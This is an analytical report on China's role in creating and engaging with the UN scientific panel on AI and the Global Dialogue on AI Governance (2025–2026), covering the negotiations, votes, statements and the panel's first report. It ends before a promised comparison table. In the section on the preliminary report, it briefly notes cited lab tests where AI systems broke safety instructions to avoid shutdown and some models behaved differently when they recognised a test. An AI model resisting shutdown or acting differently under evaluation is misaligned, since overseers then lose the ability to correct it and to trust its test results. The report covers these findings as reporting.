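# China's support for the UN scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance

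## How the two UN bodies came about and what China did before the resolution passed

On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies on artificial intelligence (AI). The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence (the Panel) has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and report once a year on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance (the Dialogue) is a yearly meeting where governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss how to govern AI. Neither body can make binding rules. A month before the Assembly created them, China had called for both to start work.

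The UN General Assembly set the rules for both bodies in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). It limited the Panel and the Dialogue to non-military AI, so they do not cover autonomous weapons, for example. It also gave them no budget of their own. The UN Secretary-General has to find staff support "within existing resources and mandates", and the Assembly encouraged states, companies, foundations and other donors to contribute voluntarily, for instance to pay for travel by participants from developing countries.

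### China's proposals before the talks began

The design of the two bodies came from a UN advisory group, not from China. The High-Level Advisory Body on AI, made up of 39 experts, officials and company executives, recommended a scientific panel and a recurring policy dialogue in September 2024, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, an analysis by Laura Caroli and Matt Mande for CSIS, a Washington think tank. The same month, UN members wrote both into the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation.

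Eleven months earlier, in October 2023, President Xi Jinping had put forward the Global AI Governance Initiative, which ends by supporting discussions within the UN framework on an international institution to govern AI. China (2025) later submitted the full text, with three of its successors, to the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development. Such an institution would go beyond an advisory panel and a forum for discussion, but China committed itself only to discussing one and did not propose its design, membership or powers.

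China set out more specific principles in the Initiative. It called for respect for national sovereignty, equal rights to develop and use AI whatever a country's size or social system, and a stronger voice for developing countries. It also opposed "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures" that keep others from the technology. Caroli and Mande interpret similar wording from China in 2025 as a reference to American export controls.

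China next turned to capacity-building, which means helping countries gain the skills, computing power, data and institutions they need to use and govern AI. On 1 July 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/311 on international cooperation in this field. China had tabled it with a core group of other states, and it passed by consensus, according to *Opening Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* (2025). The United States had led the Assembly's first AI resolution in March 2024. The Assembly recalled both resolutions in the preamble of resolution 79/325.

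China then built on its own resolution. On 27 September 2024, five days after the Global Digital Compact was adopted, it published a capacity-building plan that promised ten workshops and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. China and Zambia also set up a Group of Friends at the UN, an informal group of states interested in capacity-building. Fu reported that two seminars in Beijing and Shanghai had drawn more than 180 participants from over 40 countries by May 2025. The capacity-building plan also contains a line supporting AI risk assessment frameworks, standards and a governance system under the UN, but it does not mention the Panel or the Dialogue.

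### What China means by "main channel"

Chinese officials' set phrase for the role they want the UN to have in AI governance is "main channel" (主渠道). The phrase is not in the 2023 Initiative, but it appears in the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance, which a conference in China issued in July 2024, and in the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which the same conference series issued a year later. Fu spoke instead of the UN's "central role", apparently with the same meaning. Li Song, China's envoy to the UN in Vienna, was still using "main channel" in April 2026, according to China Daily's *Envoy* (2026). China's deputy ambassador in New York, Sun Lei, used it in May while looking ahead to the first Dialogue, as reported in Huanqiu's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向善发展* ("China calls for AI to develop for good").

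None of the official texts defines "main channel". The most careful attempt to do so comes from Jiang Tianjiao and Jiang Junji (2026), two scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai, in *以联合国为“主渠道”的全球人工智能治理进程* ("The global AI governance process with the UN as 'main channel'"). They read the phrase as giving the UN a coordinating role in a fragmented field, not exclusive authority. In this role, the UN links separate mechanisms, aligns norms and provides public goods, while other actors cooperate and take part. They place this below the regulatory power of a "dominant" actor, but above the merely technical work that the word "coordinator" suggests to them.

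That is an academic interpretation and does not bind the Chinese government, but it fits the way officials talk. In July 2025 Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu presented China's proposal for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a separate intergovernmental body. In the *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (2025) he promised that China would support the UN as the main channel and complement the UN's work through WAICO. These two promises would be hard to reconcile if "main channel" meant "only channel". But almost anything China does outside the UN is compatible with the looser meaning, so the phrase alone is poor evidence of how much China wants the UN to do.

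### The negotiations of 2025

The Global Digital Compact left open who would sit on the Panel, who would choose them and what the Dialogue would produce. *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) says that in November 2024 the president of the General Assembly asked the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, Maritza Chan Valverde and Héctor Gómez Hernández, to lead talks on these questions. The timeline in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* runs from a consultation on 17 January 2025, through a "zero draft" in March, to a fourth revision on 17 July.

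China took part in these talks as a UN member, but the positions on record are those of the Group of 77 and China, the UN bloc of developing countries with which China aligns itself. The bloc was founded in 1964. It has 134 member states, according to *Kenya plays lead role in landmark UN deal on AI governance* (Mwaniki, 2025). Kenya negotiated for the bloc and Iraq delivered its statements.

In January the Group of 77 and China spoke mostly about the digital divide and asked for "a strong intergovernmental foundation" for the Dialogue. On 19 February the bloc was more specific, saying it wanted the Panel to resemble the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in which government representatives form the plenary and scientists staff the working groups. States would also elect the bureau, the small group of officers who steer the work.

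In the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the two ambassadors instead proposed a panel of independent experts, with a selection committee to oversee nominations. On 14 March the Group of 77 and China "strongly" rejected the committee and argued that the Panel needed both "political legitimacy and scientific credibility". The European Union later said it had prioritised the Panel's scientific independence and a Dialogue open to non-governmental participants. Caroli and Mande describe the same split more broadly, saying that many Western states favour an expert-led, merit-based process while many developing countries favour one that puts sovereignty first.

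The drafts moved between these positions. The ambassadors first proposed 20 experts appointed by the Secretary-General and an advisory committee of 40 elected by the General Assembly, according to *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* from CADE, a civil society project that followed the talks. In May they replaced this with a single panel of 40 and an appointment committee, half of it chosen through states and half by the Secretary-General. They also added a "Plenary on AI" under the General Assembly, which would meet twice a year to discuss the Panel's work, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*. This plenary was the closest any draft came to the government plenary that the bloc wanted.

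After three weeks, on 4 June, the ambassadors dropped both the committee and the plenary. Under the new draft, the Secretary-General would draw up a list of 40 people after an open call, and the General Assembly would appoint them. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* says the word "non-prescriptive" also first appeared in this draft. It means that the Panel's report may inform policy but may not tell governments what to do. The same draft limited staff support to existing resources and no longer named the UN offices that would provide it.

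Few were satisfied with the June draft. *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), by the human rights organisation Global Partners Digital, called it "a clear regression" because states would control appointments and outside groups would have only one plenary segment of the Dialogue. It also reported that the Group of 77 and China could not support the text and wanted more help for developing countries in shaping their own AI policies and laws. Mwaniki quotes Kenya's ambassador thanking colleagues who had stepped in "to unlock stalemates".

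The non-military limit appeared at about this point. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* lists it as new on 24 June, but Global Partners Digital had objected to it a week earlier, arguing that many systems have both civilian and military uses, so it was probably in the June draft in some form. It is unclear who asked for it. The bloc did not raise military AI in its statements of January, February and March, and China had urged "a prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI in the 2023 Initiative.

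The last dispute was over what the Dialogue should lead to. The third revision provided for a separate General Assembly resolution on AI governance, and the fourth for a negotiated declaration. On 17 July Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) put the fourth revision under a silence procedure, meaning it would stand unless a delegation objected before one o'clock the next afternoon. A delegation presumably objected, because the General Assembly adopted a weaker version in August. That version replaced the declaration with "common understandings" and negotiations with consultations, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*.

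Set against the bloc's requests of February and March, the final text looks like this:

| The bloc's request | What the General Assembly adopted |
|---|---|
| A plenary of government representatives within the Panel | No such plenary; the Panel's co-chairs update the Assembly up to twice a year |
| A bureau elected by states | Panel members elect their own co-chairs and vice-chairs |
| No selection committee | No committee; the Secretary-General recommends, the Assembly appoints |
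| Fellowships or training through the Panel | No such scheme; the two bodies' work is to inform capacity-building by UN agencies |
| Separate Dialogue tracks for governments and for others | One shared plenary with a governmental segment |
| A Dialogue that stays in one place if it meets only once a year | Alternation between Geneva and New York |
| Policy recommendations, shared frameworks or other key outcomes | Co-chairs' summaries, then "common understandings" |
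| No high-level review | The Assembly may decide on continuation at the review of the Global Digital Compact |
| Transparent funding | Voluntary contributions must be public |

The bloc got its way on the selection committee and on transparent funding. On most of the rest it gave ground.

It is hard to tell what part China played in this bargaining. In a letter published by the United Nations (2025), the ambassadors described their June draft as a mixture of members' edits and "bridging proposals", without attributing any of them. Some of the final wording matches Chinese priorities. Open-source software and open AI models became a topic for the Dialogue in the third revision, and China had called for open-source AI in 2023. This doesn't show that China proposed the clause, since other countries want open models too. When Fu addressed the Group of Friends in early May, between two readings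 of the zero draft, he spoke about capacity-building and the UN's role but did not mention the Panel or the Dialogue.

China's clearest endorsement came on 26 July 2025, nine days after the fourth revision, in the Global AI Governance Action Plan. Its eleventh point is a call to support the "establishment and early operation" of both bodies, with the UN as the main channel and respect for national sovereignty and "developmental differences". The plan was formally a conference document, and Ma thanked other countries for contributing to it, but China has since submitted it to the UN as its own. It takes no position on who should choose the Panel's members or what the Dialogue should produce, questions that had mostly been settled by then.

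Caroli and Mande think China's support is strategic, a way to weaken American leadership in AI and gain soft power through UN-based governance. They note that China's plan came out three days after the United States published its AI Action Plan, a general strategy that includes countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. The timing gives their view some support, but it cannot explain the whole policy, because China had already backed talks on a UN institution in 2023, when the United States was also promoting international cooperation on AI.

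### The adoption and the bloc's statement

The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025, according to the UN General Assembly's record. Mwaniki writes that all 193 members "unanimously agreed". This slightly overstates the agreement, because adoption without a vote means that no state insisted on one. The United States could have insisted, since at the same meeting it demanded a recorded vote on an unrelated text and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

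Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, said the bloc had shown "considerable flexibility" but that this did not mean it was willing to compromise on its core priorities, "first and foremost" robust provisions on capacity-building. He also listed meaningful participation in nominations, a clear outcome for the Dialogue and the continuity of both bodies under a strong intergovernmental framework as concerns. International frameworks for AI, he added, must uphold national sovereignty, equity and transparency. The bloc then joined the consensus. The remark about flexibility was fair, since many of the bloc's requests had failed, and the warning about compromise suggests that the bloc meant to raise capacity-building again.

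The bloc's statements are indirect evidence of what China thinks. The phrase "the Group of 77 and China rejects" reports a common position that well over a hundred governments had to be able to accept, not China's position alone. These governments did not always agree, and in March the bloc admitted that it was "still having internal discussions" about the secretariat. A joint statement therefore shows what China was prepared to have said in its name, but not which points it pressed for or would have traded away.

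Sovereignty, capacity-building and a larger voice for developing countries all appear in China's own texts from 2023 onwards, so Iraq's statement on those points very probably reflects Chinese policy. The bloc's statement is the only evidence of China's position on the government plenary, the elected bureau and the separate tracks at the Dialogue. The UN's press account of the August meeting adds nothing about China's position, since it mentions "several speakers" on the AI resolution but names only Iraq and Denmark, which spoke for the European Union. China welcomed the resolution in its own name on 25 September, when Ma told a UN meeting in New York that it was "a significant step forward in global AI governance".

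## China and the scientific panel: the appointment vote, the Chinese members and the first report

When Ma welcomed the resolution in September 2025, the Panel had rules but no members. The UN still had to find 40 experts, the General Assembly had to appoint them, and the experts had to write a first report before the Dialogue met in July 2026. China supported all of this and also wanted the Panel to make recommendations, which the rules do not allow.

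### The rules and the search for members

After an open call for candidates, the Secretary-General draws up a list of proposed panel members, and the UN General Assembly decides whether to appoint them. The Assembly requires the call to state the criteria and candidates to disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could affect their impartiality. The Secretary-General weighs expertise, discipline, geography and gender, and gives "due consideration" to government nominees. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN staff are not eligible. Members serve three-year terms.

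Panel members serve in a personal capacity, not on behalf of a government or employer, and must keep their disclosures up to date. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing country. The panel's yearly report reviews existing research and must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel can also publish briefs on single themes.

Secretary-General António Guterres opened the call for candidates in October 2025 and announced the list on 4 February 2026, according to IISD (2026), a think tank that follows UN negotiations. Between those dates, three UN bodies (the International Telecommunication Union, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and UNESCO) reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, according to *UN General Assembly appoints 40 members to independent int'l scientific panel* (2026), from China's state news agency, Xinhua. The list covers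 37 countries, and only China, Germany and the United States have two members each, the maximum the rules allow.

The Chinese members are Wang Jian and Song Haitao. Wang founded Alibaba Cloud, belongs to the Chinese Academy of Engineering and now directs ZJ Lab, according to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026). Song is president of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Institute and has worked for years on linking new technology with policy and industry. An Associated Press story in Newsday (2026) also describes him as a dean at Shanghai Jiao Tong University.

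### The vote of 12 February 2026

The Assembly had approved the resolution without a vote, but the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list of members. The Assembly appointed the 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 UN members did not vote.

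The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Lovelace wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. According to Newsday, the United States also considered the selection of the Panel "non-transparent" and would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. Lovelace probably counted China among those regimes.

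The Panel can only publish assessments, so the charge of regulation is weak. The complaint about selection is stronger. Governments had eight days between the announcement of the list and the vote, and they voted on the list as a whole, so a state that objected to one person could only reject everyone or abstain. Ukraine abstained for this reason. Its representative had "serious reservations" about the Russian member, citing close links with Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

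China voted in favour. In its own statement it urged the Panel to make capacity-building a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries in different regions and at different stages of development. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, welcomed the list and regretted the vote. The UN's account of the meeting records no Chinese criticism of the United States, and Xinhua reported the appointment without mentioning the vote.

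The vote alone is weak evidence of China's commitment, because most American allies in Europe and Asia voted the same way. China's request about capacity-building is more informative. In the resolution, capacity-building appears only as something the Panel's work will help UN agencies do better. China wanted it to be central rather than a by-product. The request concerned emphasis and did not conflict with the mandate.

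### What China asked for in June

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021, co-chair the Panel. They briefed the General Assembly for the first time on 19 June 2026. By then the members had split into seven working groups, met in Madrid in April and nearly finished a preliminary report. The United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic transcript that may contain errors, includes China's full statement.

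China supported the Panel's "independence, objectivity, and professionalism" and described it as a bridge between science and policy and between North and South. It then made three requests:

- The Panel should respond to the concerns of developing countries. The world did not want an "AI Iron curtain", China said, and the Panel should encourage countries to share knowledge and open-source their AI technology.
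- The report's recommendations should be "practical, effective, and actionable". The Panel should identify good examples of international cooperation and offer developing countries "a scientific pathway and pragmatic recommendations".
- The Panel should stay neutral, work openly, and keep in touch with governments and with the Dialogue.

The second request is hard to reconcile with the Panel's mandate, and Bengio had already explained why. Uruguay, for the Group of 77 and China, had asked early in the meeting whether the report would include "concrete and actionable recommendations". The European Union, by contrast, had asked how the Panel would point to a need for action without overstepping its role. Bengio replied that the Panel does not produce recommendations, because it would then be "very quickly politicized" and would struggle to stick to the evidence. He said it was the Dialogue's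 job to weigh that evidence against each country's values and preferences.

China spoke about an hour later and still asked for recommendations, probably because its delegate was reading a prepared text. Ressa had also given governments some reason to expect recommendations. She told them that policy was "your job", but then added, "So we recommend, but you must create and implement policies". From the context, she seems to have meant that the Panel supplies definitions and findings, as Bengio had said more strictly.

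Developing countries disagreed on this point, though their bloc's joint statement did not show it. Brazil, Kenya and the Philippines said they expected recommendations, so China was asking for what many developing countries wanted. India, however, endorsed the joint statement and then told the Panel to avoid "policy prescription".

Part of China's request fits the rules, because the Panel can review research on which kinds of cooperation have worked, and governments can draw their own lessons from that. Telling governments which development path to take does not fit the rules. China also wants the Panel both to be neutral and to give advice, and these aims are in tension, since Bengio argued that the Panel would lose its neutrality by giving advice.

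China wanted recommendations on development, cooperation and open technology. It did not mention human oversight or the risks of AI in its statement. Russia, which also complained about unequal access, asked what steps would keep AI under human oversight as models help build their successors. Bengio answered that scientists do not yet know how to make sure AI systems follow instructions.

### What the preliminary report contains

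The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July, twelve days after the briefing. China's June statement is very unlikely to have changed the report, so comparing them shows how far they agree, but not how much influence China had.

China and the Panel agree most on the AI divide. Three of the report's eight main findings deal with the concentration of AI in a few countries and companies or with unequal access to it. The Panel argues that besides being able to use AI, countries need computing power, trained people and institutions that can test and regulate it, or they will depend on systems whose standards and safeguards they cannot control. It cites UN figures showing that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in major discussions on AI governance, and that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national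 AI strategy.

The report then lists ways to narrow the gap, such as investment in local infrastructure, joint doctoral programmes, computing credits for local developers and regional AI safety institutes. It says a Global Fund on AI, which Guterres has proposed, "may help". These measures are close to the "scientific pathway" that China wanted, although the Panel presents them as options.

Some of the report's wording is firmer than Bengio's answer in June suggests. The Panel writes that "proactive investment is needed" for languages and cultures that AI serves badly, and that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems. These statements are effectively recommendations, although the report does not list measures for governments to adopt.

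The figures on concentration are less comfortable for China. In June it spoke as one of the countries of the Global South. In the report it belongs with the United States, some way behind:

| Measure (2025) | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models produced | 59 | 35 | 13 |
| Share of computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters | 75% | 15% | 10% |

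The Panel adds that American and Chinese companies develop almost all leading general-purpose models. A country can be far behind the leader and still far ahead of nearly everyone else, but China's statements to the Panel mention only the gap with the leader.

The report supports about half of China's case on open models. The Panel says that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, let countries keep sensitive data at home and adapt AI to local conditions, and that the developer cannot later cut off access. This last point matters to any government that fears an "iron curtain". The report also credits two Chinese model families, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek, with giving open AI "a powerful impetus".

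But the same features make open models hard to control. Users can strip out the safeguards, and the developer can neither monitor misuse nor withdraw a model after release. The Panel rates the developer's ability to limit misuse as "almost none" for open-weight models and "maximum but currently insufficient" for proprietary ones. It reports that researchers consistently call for safety testing before release. When China called for open-sourcing in June, it did not make such testing a condition. But the Panel's concern has supporters in China. Fudan University wrote in its commentary on the report that open models need "stronger, institutionalized security safeguards".

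The widest gap is over loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. The Panel says that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems "are lacking". It cites laboratory tests in which AI systems broke their safety instructions to avoid a shutdown, and warns that some models can recognise a test and behave differently during it. It expects the risk to grow as AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, take on more work, including AI research.

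None of this appears in China's requests to the Panel. The omission suggests that China thought other points more worth making in its three-minute statement, but a statement that short leaves out a great deal, so it does not mean that China denies the danger. Chinese state media also reported the warning. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quoted Bengio saying that science cannot guarantee that AI "will not cause catastrophic harm".

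### The independence of the Chinese members

Chinese commentators have linked the two members to their country's diplomacy. Fudan University wrote that their participation reflects "China's active engagement" in UN governance of AI. Other countries have made similar statements. In June Poland said it was proud of the Polish member, and the United Arab Emirates said the same of its own member.

China Electronics News (2026), an industry newspaper, reported that Chinese scientists from the Panel spoke at the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and "systematically" presented China's achievements in AI, its experience of governing AI and its international contributions. The Chinese verb translated here as "presented", 宣介, means to publicise or promote. The story credits the WeChat account of China's industry ministry and the finance channel of the state broadcaster CCTV. The passage about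 the scientists comes directly after a summary of the Chinese minister's speech.

The claim is unconfirmed. The newspaper does not name or quote the scientists, or say which session they spoke in. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, Bengio and Ressa introduced the report in the opening plenary before other members spoke. Their remarks neither support nor contradict the newspaper's claim. The United Nations expected more than 30 Panel members in Geneva, and the meeting had many other sessions, so the Chinese members had plenty of chances to speak.

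If the account is accurate, the two members did not necessarily break a rule, because experts serving in a personal capacity can still describe work in their own country. The Panel's report says that members have the legal status of UN "experts on mission" and have promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government. A breach would therefore depend on whether anyone in Beijing asked them to promote China's record, and the newspaper does not say that anyone did. But a channel run by a Chinese ministry presented them as part of the national effort, which makes it harder for them to appear independent.

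Ressa gave the fullest account of the Panel's safeguards at the June briefing. She distinguished interest, which she called healthy, from interference. She said the Panel guards against interference through continuing disclosure of conflicts of interest, confidentiality arrangements, limited roles for support staff and strict limits on who can attend its meetings or see its documents. Members raise any concern about undue influence with one another. She also said that members had "held the line" under pressure from governments and from a field that industry largely funds.

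The drafting process would also make it difficult for two members out of 40 to insert a national position. Any member can challenge the wording or add evidence, and before publication each could record a disagreement at the end of the report. Bengio said that nobody did, and that no single member could block what the majority thought. Two members could more easily get a sentence softened or left out, because a group seeking consensus builds "toward the center", as Ressa admitted. Readers could not detect such a change from the published text.

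The report contains passages that the Chinese government probably did not want. The Panel warns that concentrated AI could enable "authoritarian capture", describes how AI helps governments to monitor whole populations, and cites a study of 37 countries in which language models rated states with tighter media control more favourably. It does not name China in these passages. They are reasonable evidence that nobody stripped the text of politically awkward material, although they cannot show what earlier drafts contained.

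Wang's background raises a more ordinary question about conflicts of interest. Wang founded the cloud business of Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models that the report praises. The praise is defensible, because Qwen is among the most widely used open models, and the same passage names models from the United States, Europe, Russia and elsewhere. The European Union pointed out in June that many Panel members have ties to technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes. The resolution requires members to disclose such ties but does not require the UN to publish the disclosures, so outsiders cannot easily check how the Panel handled them.

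The United Kingdom asked in February for the Panel to publish its operating procedures, and in June it asked whether the methodology would be public. The co-chairs described their working methods at length but did not answer that question. For now, outsiders have to rely on the Panel's own account of most of its safeguards.

In its first report, the Panel thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American philanthropic organisation, for money and other help, and says it could not have done its work without them. China is not on the list, which makes it difficult to argue that it bought influence over the report. It also means that, up to July 2026, China had supported the Panel only with votes, statements and two experts, at a time when Bengio was asking governments to pay for further meetings.

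## China at the Global Dialogue: the New York launch of 2025 and the Geneva meeting of 2026

Vice Foreign Minister Ma spoke for China at the Dialogue's launch in New York in September 2025. In June 2026, Bengio told governments that the Dialogue was for weighing the Panel's evidence against their own values. China sent its industry minister to the first full meeting, in Geneva in July 2026. Ma and the industry minister both spoke mainly about the rights of countries, access to technology and the role of the UN.

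### How the Dialogue works

The UN General Assembly created the Dialogue so that governments and others could discuss cooperation on AI and share what has worked. The discussions are meant to help AI serve the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030, and to narrow digital divides. The Assembly listed seven subjects:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems
- gaps in capacity, including computing power and skills in developing countries
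- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI
- interoperability, or how well different countries' approaches to governing AI fit together
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and "robust human oversight" of AI systems
- open-source software, open data and open AI models

The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alongside an existing UN conference. The president of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The co-chairs choose the main topics and afterwards write their own non-binding summary of the discussion.

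Development is part of the Dialogue's stated purpose, so a country may speak mostly about it. China also raises national sovereignty and the UN's place in AI governance at nearly every opportunity, though neither is listed as part of that purpose.

### Ma Zhaoxu's speech at the launch

Ma based his speech of 25 September 2025 on five principles from the Global Governance Initiative, a general plan for reforming international institutions that President Xi had proposed a few weeks earlier. The principles were not designed for AI, and some fit it better than others.

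The first was sovereign equality. Ma said that every country, whatever its size or wealth, has a right to develop AI and to take part in decisions about it. He wanted developing countries to have more say, so that governance would not become "the exclusive purview of wealthy nations".

On the international rule of law, Ma asked countries to uphold the UN Charter, to "resist the overstretching of the national security concept" and to keep AI from becoming a tool of hegemony. This was probably another reference to American export controls. He did not say how to tell a legitimate security measure from an overstretched one. The official readout, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), includes the warning about hegemony but omits the line about national security.

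For Ma, multilateralism meant supporting the UN as the main channel and coordinating development strategies, governance rules and technical standards until there is a global framework that most countries accept. This was the most ambitious part of the speech, because the Dialogue has no power to set standards, and Ma did not say who would write them.

Ma explained the fourth principle, a people-centred approach, in terms of countries, though the phrase sounds close to human rights. He said AI should advance human civilisation and let all countries share its benefits and drive their own development.

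Under the fifth, real actions, Ma promised that China would support the Secretary-General's initiatives and carry out the Global Digital Compact and the 2024 resolution on capacity-building. He cited China's training programmes and a new "AI Plus" cooperation initiative but gave no figures. He also hoped that the Dialogue and WAICO would reinforce each other. He did not mention AI safety, human rights or human oversight.

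Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China at the same meeting, asked for affordable financing, technology transfer and "practical, actionable and implementable outcomes" from the Dialogue. Ma mentioned neither financing nor technology transfer. His geopolitical points, about hegemony, national security and the main channel, did not appear in the bloc's speech.

China also organised events of its own. On 25 November 2025 its Geneva mission and those of Pakistan and Zambia held a meeting on solidarity in AI governance. Tatiana Valovaya, the head of the UN's Geneva office, thanked the three missions in *Director-General's remarks at the Opening of the "Geneva Dialogue"* (2025).

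### The minister's statement in Geneva

The first full meeting, on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Sending a minister was therefore a sign of interest, but not an unusual one. The United States took part at working level. Its speaker, a White House science adviser, talked about AI adoption, economic growth and liberty, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026).

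The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, had consulted governments and other groups for six months and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, and most of the others put safety first. China's emphasis on capacity-building therefore matched what most governments wanted.

Li Lecheng, the minister of industry and information technology, led the Chinese delegation and spoke on the first day. Ministers had three minutes each. The United Nations transcript is automatic and even gets his name wrong, so his exact words are uncertain, but the content is clear. He made three proposals:

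- **AI for all.** Every country has an equal right to develop AI and benefit from it. China would use its capacity-building plan and the Group of Friends that it runs with Zambia to support other countries, especially in the Global South.
- **Open-source cooperation.** Li called open-source AI "a shared asset for all humanity" and said that Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen had made AI much cheaper to adopt.
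- **Joint governance.** AI brings unforeseen risks as well as opportunities, so development and safety need to be in balance. China wanted ethics reviews of technology, and frameworks, standards and norms based on broad consensus.

China Electronics News summarised all three proposals but left out the remark about risks. It also placed the speech in the opening ceremony, but according to the UN transcript, only the co-chairs and senior UN officials spoke there, and Li spoke about twentieth in the government session that followed. The transcript partly supports the newspaper's other claim, that Chinese members of the Panel promoted their country's record. Song Haitao, presenting his working group's findings, said that China's cooperation with the UN had empowered developing countries, but this was one sentence in a speech about measuring AI and its governance.

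Minister Li announced no new programme or money. China had pledged to hold 200 training programmes before the Geneva meeting. Li Ming, a spokesman for China's aid agency, announced that pledge on 30 December 2025, as China Daily reported at the time. The programmes are for Global South countries, run over five years and cover the digital economy as well as AI, so it is unclear how many will be about AI. Xi separately offered 5,000 training places eleven days after the minister's speech, according to Xinhua's *China to provide 5,000 AI training opportunities for developing countries* (2026).

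On 5 July, the day before the Dialogue opened, the UN launched a network of centres for AI capacity-building, with a centre at Fudan University as a founding member. China's deputy ambassador in Geneva, Shen Jian, promised to help the network find more partners, according to Xinhua's *China attends launch of global AI capacity development network* (2026). More than 20 countries have nominated centres, so China is one of many contributors.

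### Jia Guide on digital sovereignty

China's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, Jia Guide, spoke about the AI divide on the first day of the meeting, according to a short official account from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). Jia repeated the call for the UN to be the main channel and for a focus on capacity-building. He defined digital sovereignty as countries' right "to independently choose AI products without being coerced into taking sides".

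Jia defines sovereignty narrowly, as a buyer's freedom to choose a supplier. People usually use the term for a state's control over the data, infrastructure and technology on its territory, and other speakers in Geneva used it in roughly that sense. Eswatini's prime minister wanted support for "sovereign capability", and the EU described its plans for a European AI industry as sovereign. Under Jia's definition, a country that bought all its AI from one foreign company, and could neither inspect nor change it, would still count as sovereign as long as nobody had forced the choice.

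The definition suits China, which exports AI and whose main rival, the United States, discourages other countries from buying it. It would also bar China from pressing its partners to avoid American products, though Jia did not say this explicitly. For developing countries, it addresses only part of the problem, since the Panel had just warned them about depending on systems they cannot control.

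### The two groups of friends

China also worked through two informal groups of states in Geneva. One of them, the Group of Friends of Global Governance, whose name echoes Xi's initiative, held a seminar on AI and inclusive development on 7 July. Li presented China's achievements in AI, and Jia called for AI to develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair" direction. Speakers included a deputy prime minister of Kazakhstan, Pakistan's technology minister, a Russian deputy foreign minister and the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill. More than 200 people came, among them American, British and French officials, according to Xinhua's *日内瓦"全球治理之友小组"举办AI向善普惠发展研讨会* (2026) ("Geneva Group of Friends of Global Governance holds seminar on AI for good and inclusive development"). Xinhua also reported that participants considered the seminar a positive contribution to AI governance, without saying which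 ones. The officials' attendance does not show that they endorsed it, especially in the case of the Americans.

Zambia's ambassador delivered a statement to the Dialogue for the Group of Friends on capacity-building, which China co-chairs according to China Daily. The statement was blunter than Li's. It urged states not to apply unilateral economic measures that break international law, and asked that the Dialogue help keep supply chains stable. It also said countries should choose their own path in AI to protect their "technological sovereignty, national security and development interests". Ma, by contrast, had warned against stretching national security too far.

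The group was also more specific than Li about safety. It proposed a safety cooperation framework in which countries would share risk assessment tools and safety test data. It wanted AI models to be transparent, accountable and unbiased, and suppliers to obey the laws of the countries where people use their products. China presumably agreed to this as co-chair, but other members also had input on the text, so it is weaker evidence of Chinese policy than the minister's speech.

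### What China stressed and what it left out

Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China in Geneva, and Roberto Viola, a senior European Commission official, spoke for the EU. The table compares their statements with Li's on the Dialogue's seven subjects.

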